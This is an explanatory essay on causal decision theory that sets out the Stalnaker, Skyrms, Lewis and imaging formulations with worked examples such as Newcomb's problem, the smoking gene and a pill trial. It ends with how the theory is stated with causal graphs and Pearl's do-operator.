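# Causal decision theory: how it is defined, and whether an agent that follows it can learn what causes what

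## What question does causal decision theory answer, and what must it be given first?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should choose the act that it expects to bring about the best results, given its beliefs about what its acts can influence. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent should choose the act that would give it the best news about how things will turn out. The two rules often pick the same act. CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish them, according to Paul Weirich's survey *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

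In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that a sensible person facing a major decision asks, for each possible act, what would happen if they did it. Answering that question requires some beliefs about what affects what. A patient deciding whether to take a pill, for example, needs a view on whether the pill works. Causal decision theory uses such beliefs, and one objection to it is that an agent who follows it can never learn some of them. Whether this objection is fair depends partly on what the theory contains and what the agent must supply.

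### The parts of a decision problem

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the standard concepts with an example. Someone finds a mushroom that may be a tasty paddy straw or a poisonous death cap, and wonders whether to eat it. The *acts*, or options, are eating it and leaving it. The *states* are the outside circumstances that determine which act leads to which result. Here the two states are that the mushroom is a paddy straw and that it is a death cap. The *outcomes* are the possible results, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. Here they are being satisfied, hungry or dead.

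The states must form a *partition*, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. "It will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" form a partition. "It will rain" and "it will be windy" do not, because both might happen, or neither.

The remaining inputs are two sets of numbers. A *utility* measures how much the agent values an outcome. Schwarz gives +1 to a good meal, −1 to going hungry and −100 to death. People care about more than money and their own comfort, so utilities can reflect other things too. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and credences obey the laws of probability. If the forager is 0.8 confident that the mushroom is a paddy straw, and the only other possibility is a death cap, the credence in death cap must be 0.2.

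The *expected utility* of an act is a weighted average. For each state, multiply the utility of the outcome that the act would have in that state by the credence in the state, then add up the products:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Eating the mushroom comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it comes to −1 whatever the mushroom is. So the forager should leave it, even though it is probably edible, and with these utilities eating becomes the better choice only when the credence in paddy straw passes about 0.98. (The word "expected" is a little unfortunate. Nobody who eats the mushroom expects to end up with −19.2 of anything.)

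The usual rule for changing credences in response to evidence relies on *conditional credence*, the credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. It equals the credence in both propositions divided by the credence in the one supposed. For example, someone with credence 0.3 in snow tomorrow and 0.2 in snow with wind has credence 2/3 in wind given snow. The rule, called *conditionalisation*, is that after learning E, the agent's new credence in any hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, a person has credence 1/2 that a liquid is acidic, and credence 9/10 that it is acidic given that litmus paper dipped into it turns red. When the person sees the paper turn red, conditionalisation raises their credence that the liquid is acidic to 9/10.

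The rule assumes that E is everything the agent has just learned. It also carries old opinions forward whether or not they were sensible, and this limit matters for questions about learning. Schwarz imagines a castaway who sees a hundred green birds on an island. If the castaway arrived firmly convinced that a hundred green birds would be followed by a pink one, conditionalising on the hundred green birds makes the castaway confident that the next bird will be pink. An agent's beliefs therefore depend on both its evidence and its *priors*, the credences it had before any evidence arrived.

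### Why the states must be independent of the acts

The formula for expected utility leads to absurd choices if the agent picks the wrong states. Weirich and Schwarz both use the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her states are "I will pass" and "I will not pass". Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not have studied. Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning that it has the better outcome in every state, so she goes to a party instead of studying.

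Her mistake is to treat passing as something already fixed, when studying makes it more likely. Schwarz puts numbers on the case. Each cell gives the utility of an outcome, with the student's credence in the state on the supposition that she performs that act:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (credence 0.9) | −8 (credence 0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (credence 0.2) | −2 (credence 0.8) |

One fix is to let the credences vary with the act in this way. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

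The other repair keeps a single credence for each state but describes the states so that studying cannot alter them. Suppose that studying never makes anyone fail. The possibilities are then that she would pass whether or not she studied, that she would pass only if she studied, and that she would fail regardless. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 match the figures above:

| | Pass either way (0.2) | Pass only if she studies (0.7) | Fail either way (0.1) |
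|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Studying again comes to 0.1 and not studying to −0.6. Dominance has gone, because in the middle column studying is better.

So the states must be independent of the acts, but "independent" can mean three things. Passing is *logically* independent of studying because all four combinations are possible, so the student's faulty table already meets this weak condition. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if supposing the act leaves the agent's credence in the state unchanged. It is *causally* independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Schwarz notes in the textbook's chapter on probability that probabilistic independence is a feature of someone's beliefs, so it can hold for one person and fail for another.

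Probabilistic dependence and causal dependence do not always occur together. Weirich gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, so the tosses are probabilistically dependent for anyone who does not know the bias, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. The difference does not matter for the student, because her credence in passing is higher given studying only because she thinks studying helps. Her original table fails whether dependence is read as probabilistic or causal.

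EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts. An agent can also compute EDT's values from states that lack this independence by the first repair, replacing each plain credence with a credence conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) × U(Oₙ)

The classic statement of this approach is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The formula doesn't mention causes, which some consider a merit because philosophers agree so little about what causation is. David Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory*, which sets out his own causal version, grants that Jeffrey's theory is simple, elegant and powerful.

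CDT requires the states to be causally independent of the acts, and weights the outcomes by the agent's unconditional credences in those states. Its defenders have written the rule in several ways, which agree in ordinary cases. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had already made the case for considering causes. An act can be a sign of something good without contributing to it. Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich" would count this as a reason to perform the act, because performing it changes the agent's evidence but not the facts.

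### Newcomb's problem

Stalnaker was responding to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this and wants only money. Nozick supposed that the prediction was almost certainly correct; Schwarz makes the agent 95% confident that it is correct, whichever act the agent chooses.

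| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the weights are credences conditional on the act. Given one-boxing, the agent is 95% confident that the million is there. Given two-boxing, the agent is 5% confident. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility:

- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
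- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

With these payoffs, an agent who follows EDT takes one box as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable.

CDT can use the table's two states as they are, because nothing the agent does today can alter what the predictor put in the box yesterday. Let *q* be the agent's credence that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q*. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly 1,000 more for every value of *q*, as in each column of the table, so the 95% figure doesn't affect the ranking.

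The two theories use the same arithmetic but disagree about which states to apply it to. Weirich redraws the problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Two-boxing now pays $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent gives a correct prediction a probability of 0.95 whichever act it supposes, so these states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the plain formula again yields 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. But the states are not causally independent of the acts, because once the predictor has forecast one-boxing, say, the agent makes the forecast right by one-boxing and wrong by two-boxing. Each side can therefore accuse the other of repeating the student's mistake.

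The main argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1 million, while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000, and the agent only wants money. Two-boxers answer that the opaque box either contains the million or doesn't, and that taking both boxes gets $1,000 more in either case. A friend who wished the agent well and could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years.

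An agent who follows CDT still treats its own choice as evidence. Stalnaker pointed out that an agent who has taken both boxes would be rational to bet that the million is missing, since conditionalising on the choice makes an empty box very likely. CDT only forbids counting such evidence in favour of an act that does not bring about the good outcome it indicates.

An act can be correlated with an outcome it does not cause in ordinary life, as well as in science fiction like Newcomb's problem. Schwarz uses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that a person believes this, values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and has a credence in cancer of 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking. EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, so it favors abstaining. CDT rates smoking higher by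 1, because the person enjoys smoking and it does not affect their health, whether or not they have the gene. Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker already feels the desire, and that once the smoker takes it into account, the act of smoking is no further evidence of cancer.

Real smokers, though, were rarely certain whether smoking causes cancer. Stalnaker's letter describes a man who gives equal credence to the genetic explanation and to the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. The statistics are the same under both hypotheses, but what he should do according to CDT depends on how he divides his confidence between them.

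### What goes in and what comes out

The agent has to supply the following before CDT can give an answer:

- **Options:** the acts open to the agent at the time of choice.
- **Utilities:** how much the agent values each possible outcome.
- **Credences about causal dependence:** how confident the agent is in each hypothesis about what its acts would and would not affect.

The theory returns a ranking of the options by causal expected utility, and the agent should choose one from the top.

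The calculation does not check whether the credences are reasonable. If the student moved her 0.7 from "pass only if she studies" to "fail either way", the expected utility of studying would fall to −6.2 while that of not studying stayed at −0.6, and CDT would recommend the party. That would be the right answer given her beliefs, even if the beliefs were poor. Schwarz treats how to act in light of one's beliefs and goals as a separate question from what to believe. Weirich wants a comprehensive CDT that would also explain how evidence gives rise to causal probabilities. On either view, the student needs her 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 before she can rank her options, and the formula for expected utility does not produce them.

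## How do Lewis, Skyrms and the textbooks define causal decision theory?

To decide whether to study, the student needed to consider states that her studying could not alter. The philosophers who developed causal decision theory built this requirement into their formulas in several ways. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, counts four versions, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel, and says they share an idea. What an act leads to depends on circumstances that the act does not influence. The agent should work out how good the act would be in each of those circumstances and average the results, weighting each by its credence in that circumstance. Lewis also thought the versions differ mainly in emphasis and formulation.

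The formulas below use the notation of the original papers, with small changes. P(X) is the agent's credence in X, and P(X | Y) is its credence in X given Y. A is an act. Σ means the sum over the members of a partition. V(X) is how good the agent takes X to be. If X settles everything the agent cares about, V(X) is the utility of X. Otherwise, V(X) is the average utility of the ways X could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each of them given X.

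### What would happen if the agent did this?

Stalnaker proposed the earliest version in his letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed it:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum has one term for each possible outcome O. The symbol □→ stands for a *counterfactual* conditional, so A □→ O means "if the agent did A, O would result". According to Weirich's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker explained in 1968 that such a conditional is true if O holds in the nearest *possible world* in which the agent does A. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the nearest is the one most like the actual world.

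The student had credence 0.2 that she would pass whether or not she studied and 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied. "If I studied, I would pass" is true in both cases, so its probability is 0.9. "If I didn't study, I would pass" is true only in the first, so its probability is 0.2. With these probabilities, the formula again gives a value of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

A credence in a counterfactual differs from a conditional credence. Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already know, including that Hitler never used such weapons, we would conclude that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what would have happened had the German programme succeeded, it seems likely that he would have used them. EDT relies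 on conditional credences, which capture the first kind of supposition, while CDT needs the second.

Even counterfactuals can be ambiguous. Imagine someone who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that two remarks about this person can both sound true:

- "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would have got $1,000,000."
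- "If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take both, so you would have got nothing."

CDT needs the reading on which the latter remark is true. This reading holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences. An agent therefore needs some view about what its choice influences before it can assign a probability to the conditional.

Gibbard and Harper used the same conditionals to define causal independence. According to Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, they count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would obtain under one act if and only if it would obtain under the other. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* uses the agent's credences instead. The agent takes S to be independent of A when P(A □→ S) = P(S). If this holds for every act and state in the table,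 the agent can use its unconditional credences in the states, and it should choose an act that is better in every state.

### Skyrms's and Lewis's formulas

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on counterfactuals, because he found them ambiguous. He separated the things that an agent's act may influence from the things it may not. In his formula each Kᵢ is a full specification of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and each Cⱼ is a way that things within its influence could turn out:

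U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × [Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) × V(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)]

The part in square brackets is the expected value of the act if the outside factors are as Kᵢ describes. The agent computes this for every Kᵢ and then averages the results, weighting each by its credence in that Kᵢ. Skyrms called this average the act's *K-expectation*.

Lewis's formula is shorter:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Here each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a proposition that states in full whether and how the agent's present acts can influence each thing it cares about. Exactly one K is true, and the agent usually doesn't know which.

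To illustrate the two formulas, suppose a patient is deciding whether to take a pill. Recovery has a utility of 10 for her, and the pill has a side effect with a utility of −1. The pill helps only people whose bodies absorb it, and she has credence 0.5 that hers does.

| | Chance of recovery with the pill | Chance of recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| K₁: her body absorbs the drug | 0.9 | 0.4 |
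| K₂: her body does not absorb it | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On Skyrms's formula she starts inside the brackets. If K₁ is true, taking the pill is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. If K₂ is true, it is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3. Going without is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 in both cases. She then averages:

- Take the pill: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5
- Go without: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

Lewis's formula uses V(pill & K₁), the average utility of the ways she could take the pill with K₁ true. The two ways are recovering and not recovering, and her credences in them are 0.9 and 0.1. V(pill & K₁) is therefore also 8, and V(pill & K₂) is also 3, so the totals are again 5.5 and 4. The formulas agree because the expression in Skyrms's brackets is Lewis's V(A & K) written out in full, as Weirich notes. If *q* is her credence that her body absorbs the drug, the pill is worth 3 + 5*q*, so she should take it whenever *q*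 is above 0.2.

Skyrms's and Lewis's Ks differ a little. Skyrms's K₁ is a fact about the patient's body, while Lewis's would be a pair of counterfactuals: if she took the pill, her chance of recovery would be 0.9, and if she didn't, it would be 0.4. Lewis was more tentative about this account of dependency hypotheses in terms of chances than about his formula. He thought agreement on how to use dependency hypotheses mattered much more than disagreements about what they are.

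Skyrms's specifications may also contain more detail than Lewis's. The patient could divide K₁, in which her body absorbs the drug, according to whether her neighbour is asleep or awake. This changes nothing, since taking the pill is worth 8 in either case. Gallow proves more generally that subdividing the hypotheses makes no difference as long as each hypothesis, together with an act, fixes the chances of what will happen, and the agent's credences match those chances.

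### Which credence goes in front?

EDT's formula can use exactly the same hypotheses:

- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)
- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K)

CDT and EDT differ only in the weight they give each K. CDT uses the agent's credence in K, and EDT uses the agent's credence in K given that it performs the act.

Newcomb's problem involves two hypotheses. On the first, taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. On the second, taking one box would bring nothing and taking both would bring $1,000. These payoffs are the same in CDT and EDT, but the weights differ. CDT gives the first hypothesis the same weight whichever act the agent is evaluating. EDT gives it a weight of 0.95 when evaluating one-boxing and 0.05 when evaluating two-boxing, so its totals are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

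If the act is no evidence about K, then P(K | A) equals P(K) and the theories agree. This is true of the patient if her choice is no evidence about whether her body absorbs the drug. Armendt says that in the other cases EDT leaves out the agent's belief that its act has no influence on K, and uses only the correlation between the act and K.

The credence P(K) that CDT uses is unconditional only in the sense that it doesn't suppose the act under evaluation. It is the agent's credence at the time of choice, so it reflects everything the agent has learned by then. If a blood test raises the patient's credence in K₁ from 0.5 to 0.8, her weight for K₁ becomes 0.8 and the pill is worth 7. Once she has acted, she can conditionalise on her act and on whatever follows it without violating the formula.

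P(K) can also depend on what the agent expects to do. Someone facing Newcomb's predictor who is almost sure of taking both boxes should be almost sure that the opaque box is empty. If they think they are equally likely to take one box or both, their credence that it contains the million should be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. The agent's expectations don't change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, but they do in some other problems. Those problems led to proposals that an act should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it is still best supposing the agent has chosen it.

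### Why the partition matters

Unlike EDT's formula, Lewis's can give different answers for different partitions, so an agent who uses it with the wrong states can get the wrong value. Titelbaum gives an example from Jeffrey, in which a nation is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow its lead. War is worse if both sides have the weapons, and peace is better without them.

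| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

The nation's leaders have a credence in war of 0.1 if they arm and 0.8 if they disarm. They think arming makes war less likely because the weapons would deter an attack.

Suppose they put "war" and "peace" into Lewis's formula as if these were dependency hypotheses. If they consider themselves equally likely to arm or disarm, their unconditional credence in war is 0.45. The formula then gives arming a value of 0.45 × (−100) + 0.55 × 0 = −45, and disarming a value of 0.45 × (−50) + 0.55 × 50 = 5. Disarming would come out 50 higher whatever their credence in war, because it is better by 50 in both war and peace.

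This is the student's mistake again. The leaders have treated war as something their decision cannot affect, although they believe that it can. If arming never provokes a war that disarming would have avoided, the right hypotheses are these:

| | War either way (0.1) | War only if they disarm (0.7) | Peace either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 |

The expected utility of arming is now −10 and that of disarming is −30, so given their beliefs, they should arm. Someone who thought the weapons had no effect on the risk of war would put all their credence in the two outer columns, and would disarm.

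Stalnaker's formula gives the right values even with the states "war" and "peace", because its weights are the leaders' credences in conditionals such as "if we armed, there would be war". Schwarz says the same about a formula that uses credences under subjunctive supposition. That formula works with any set of states detailed enough that a state and an act together settle everything the agent cares about. So an agent must bring in its causal beliefs either when it picks the states or when it sets the weights.

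Lewis also required that every dependency hypothesis be compatible with every option, and that the agent give each combination some credence, however small. Otherwise V(A & K) would be undefined, since it would be an average over possibilities to which the agent gives no credence. Lewis thought a rational agent would never have this problem. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, quotes his reason: "Absolute certainty is tantamount to firm resolve never to change your mind".

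### Imaging

Howard Sobel and James Joyce formulated the theory in terms of *imaging*, a way of revising credences. An agent that images on A moves its credence in each possible world to the world, or worlds, that would or might result if A were true. By contrast, conditionalising on A means discarding every world where A is false and scaling up the credences in the rest.

Newcomb's problem shows the contrast. Suppose again that the agent considers itself equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 95% reliable.

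| World | Credence | Conditionalised on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Takes one box, box empty | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, box empty | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the 0.475 from the bottom row has moved to the world where the agent takes one box and finds it empty, because taking one box would not have put any money in it. Imaging therefore leaves the agent's credence in the million at 0.5, whereas conditionalising raised it to 0.95. Under imaging, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing is worth 501,000.

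In symbols, let W be a possible world and let Wᴬ(X) be the share of W's credence that goes to worlds where X is true when the agent images on A. The imaged credence in X is then Pᴬ(X) = Σ P(W) × Wᴬ(X), adding over all the worlds, and the expected utility of an act is

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

Sobel understood the shares as a kind of chance. If tossing the coin in a given world would have a one-half chance of producing heads, then imaging on the toss moves half of that world's credence to worlds where the coin lands heads. Joyce similarly took Pᴬ(W) to measure how likely the agent thinks W would be if it performed A.

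Rabinowicz shows that Lewis's formula is a special case of imaging. An agent gets Lewis's values if it spreads each world's credence over the worlds where it does A and the same dependency hypothesis K is true, in proportion to the agent's credences in those worlds given A and K. The dispute between Lewis and Sobel can then be described as a disagreement about which imaging rule to use.

### When the versions agree and when they come apart

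Gallow gives the conditions under which all these formulas assign the same values. The main one is that for every act there is a fact about which outcome would result. Each outcome must also settle everything the agent cares about and consist of an act combined with a state. Dependency hypotheses must be lists of what would result from each act, and imaging must follow the chances that outcomes would have if the agent performed the act.

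Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas then agree because the credence in "if I studied, I would pass" is the sum of the credences in the dependency hypotheses on which studying would lead to a pass. For the student, those credences were 0.2 and 0.7. Lewis's formula adds up the hypotheses one at a time, while Stalnaker's first groups them by outcome.

The condition fails if some things are left to chance. Gallow imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes it will lose either $99 or $100. But suppose that nothing settles how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. "If I took the bet, I would lose $99" is then false, and so is "If I took the bet, I would lose $100". An agent who is certain of this gives both conditionals a credence of zero, so Stalnaker's formula multiplies both losses by zero. The bet's calculated value is then 0, the same as turning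 it down, so the formula permits taking a bet that is sure to lose money.

Lewis's formula avoids this problem because his dependency hypotheses concern chances. If the coin is fair, the agent can be certain of the dependency hypothesis that taking the bet would give heads and tails a chance of one half each. The bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, and the agent should turn it down. Some philosophers keep Stalnaker's formula by holding that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, even if nobody can find it out.

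Joyce also doubted that there is always a fact about the chances. For example, he thought nothing in the actual world makes any particular answer reasonable if we ask for the chance that a child someone never had would have become a dentist. This would leave gaps in Lewis's hypotheses, so Joyce preferred imaging, which can still assign a number. Lewis shared some of this worry. He admitted that his approach and Sobel's would differ if the chances were ever undefined, and left the choice between them for later.

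The versions can also disagree when the chances are well defined. Rabinowicz describes an agent who believes that an act would start a random process with a one-half chance of a good result, but who also has a hunch that the good result will occur. Suppose the good result is worth 100, the bad one is worth 0, and the agent could have 60 for certain instead. Its credence in the good result, given the act and the hypothesis about chances, is 0.8. Lewis's formula uses the 0.8, so the gamble is worth 80 and the agent should take it. Sobel's uses the chance of one half, so the gamble is worth 50 and the agent should take the 60.

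Lewis regarded such cases as abnormal and had no firm view about them. Rabinowicz objected that Lewis could not dismiss them on the grounds that premonitions are irrational, since Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people on the basis of whatever beliefs they have. Rabinowicz proposes using *centered* chances, which depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. If an act actually leads to a bad result that was very unlikely, the centered chance of that result, given the act, is one. He expects his theory to differ from the others in practice only in rather peculiar cases.

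### Is the theory about causes or counterfactuals?

People often summarise CDT as the rule to choose the act with the best effects. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that this slogan is wrong, and that philosophers should adopt "counterfactual decision theory" instead. In one of his examples, which Gallow discusses at length, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. You could throw your own rock, which would take some effort, and it would knock the other rock aside and break the window.

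You want the window to break, and your throw would cause it to break. But it will break whether or not you throw, so throwing is a waste of effort. On every standard version of CDT, you shouldn't throw. Hedden objects that a theory about the effects of acts should not imply this.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had already suggested an answer in 2013 by distinguishing two causal relations. One holds between particular events, as when your throw causes the window to break. The other is dependence, or influence, which is absent in this case because the window would have broken even if you hadn't thrown. Hitchcock argued that CDT uses the second relation, and Gallow agrees. You would be to blame for the broken window because your throw caused it, but you had no control over whether it broke. Gallow concludes that the theory deserves the name "causal", although its founders sometimes wrote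 loosely about effects.

Hedden also worried about acts that people value for their own sake. Suppose you enjoy walking and hope for cake rather than jello at dinner, which is already prepared, so a walk won't change it. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would leave out the pleasure of walking. Gallow replies that Lewis's formula assigns a value to an act together with a hypothesis, and so includes the act. Suppose the walk and the cake are worth 2 each, jello and staying at home are worth 0, and cake and jello are equally likely. Then walking has a value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home has a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

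Hedden's remaining objection involves determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together determine everything that happens. Q is the proposition that these laws and this initial state determine that you take bet A.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | $10 | −$1 |

You are nearly certain that determinism is true. If you take bet A, Q is almost certainly true and you win a dollar. If you take bet B, Q is false and you lose a dollar, so A looks clearly better. But B pays more than A whether Q is true or false, and you control neither the laws nor the initial state, so Hedden thought that CDT must favour B.

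Gallow answers that Q and its negation are not dependency hypotheses in Lewis's sense. Lewis required every hypothesis to be compatible with every option, and you cannot take bet B in a world where the laws and initial state determine that you take A. On Lewis's own account of counterfactuals, there are two relevant hypotheses. B would lose $1 under both, while A would win $1 under the first and lose $10 under the second. You are nearly certain that the first is true if you take A, and that the second is true if you take B. If *p* is your credence that you will take A, then A is worth 11*p* − 10 and B is worth −1. So you should take A if *p* is above 9/11, and B if it is below.

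A particular account of counterfactuals makes the right bet depend on which bet you expect to make. Some will find this odd, but Hedden's theory would have the same result if he adopted that account. On a rival account, the microscopic details of the distant past would have been different if you had chosen differently, and every version of CDT then recommends A. McNamara takes the difficulty more seriously in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. He notes that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if you had chosen differently in a deterministic world, either a law would have been broken or the past would have been different. He adds that several authors have used this to construct counterexamples to CDT.

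Hedden's examples are evidence against the slogan about effects, but they give much less reason to abandon the formulas, which Hedden largely accepts. Gallow says that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce also kept the word "causal" because they wanted to leave room for disagreement about what causal influence is. Joyce, for instance, showed how to build dependency hypotheses from statistical relations between factors, from objective chances or from counterfactuals, and let readers choose.

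### What the textbooks include

Textbooks and reference works usually present one or two of these formulas and mention that there are others. Schwarz defines CDT using states that are causally independent of the acts, then gives the formula with subjunctive supposition and warns that the two may not be equivalent. Titelbaum presents Gibbard and Harper's version in his main text and Lewis's in an endnote. Weirich starts from "the probability of a state if one performs an act", explains that in CDT this means a causal probability, and then goes through Stalnaker's, Skyrms's and Lewis's formulas.

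None of these presentations explains in any detail how an agent arrives at its causal beliefs. Their examples state the causal facts at the outset. In Titelbaum's example, a drinker wonders whether to order a third appletini. People with addictive personalities tend both to order a third drink and to become smokers, and the drinker does not want to become a smoker. Titelbaum stipulates that genes determine whether someone has such a personality, so the drink can't make any difference, and the drinker may as well enjoy it. Titelbaum does not say how the drinker knows about the genes.

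Titelbaum covers learning before his decision theory chapter, in chapters on credences and how evidence supports hypotheses. Schwarz mentions the related worry that causation is obscure, and notes that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. This worry is more about what causal beliefs mean than about how anyone gets them.

Armendt comes closer to the question when he discusses EDT, where he says that an agent may have useful conditional credences without knowing much about causal structure. The credences might come from observing repeated trials or just from a hunch. EDT uses them whatever their source, as long as they obey the laws of probability. The same goes for CDT and its credences in dependency hypotheses.

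Armendt's main result is a *representation theorem* for Skyrms's version of CDT. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one set of credences and one utility scale (apart from the choice of zero and unit) on which the agent prefers acts with higher K-expectation. The conditions require the preferences to fit together in an orderly way, but they don't require the agent to have good evidence for its causal beliefs. Two patients could satisfy the conditions and share utilities, while the first has credence 0.1 that her body absorbs the drug and the second has credence 0.9. The pill is worth 3.5 to the first and 7.5 to the second, and going without is worth 4 to both, so under CDT only the second should take it.

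## How is the theory stated with causal graphs?

The two patients at the end of the last section differ only in their beliefs about what the pill would do. Lewis represented such beliefs as credences in dependency hypotheses, and Stalnaker as credences in counterfactuals. Since the 1990s, some philosophers and computer scientists have represented them with causal graphs, which statisticians also use to work out the effects of treatments and policies.

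### Graphs, probabilities and the do-operator

A *causal graph* consists of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*. Each variable comes with a set of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete combination of values:

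P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This relies on the *causal Markov condition*, the assumption that a variable, given the values of its parents, is probabilistically independent of everything else it does not influence.

The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has four variables: the agent's disposition (D), its act (A), the forecast (F) and the outcome (O). The disposition influences both the act and the forecast, and these two determine the outcome. So

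P(D, A, F, O) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(F | D) × P(O | A, F)

Suppose half of all agents are disposed to take one box, agents act on their disposition 95% of the time, and the predictor reads dispositions perfectly. Multiplying the factors gives the same credences as in the imaging example. For instance, the probability that an agent is disposed to one-box, does so and finds the million is 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.475.

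CDT uses the probability of finding the million under an *intervention*, which sets the act from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates this with a medical trial. People who take a substance get a disease less often, perhaps because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise more. If researchers pay some people to take it and give others a placebo, the correlation should disappear, because taking the substance is no longer a sign that someone is health-conscious.

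The *do-operator*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, carries out such an intervention on paper. To compute what happens under do(A = one box), delete the factor P(A | D) and put "one box" wherever A appears in the other factors:

P(D, F, O | do(A = one box)) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(O | one box, F)

On the graph, intervening on the act removes the arrow from the disposition to the act and leaves the other arrows in place. The probability of the million is then 0.5 whichever act the agent considers, as it was under imaging. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber proves that intervening and imaging agree in every causal model without loops.

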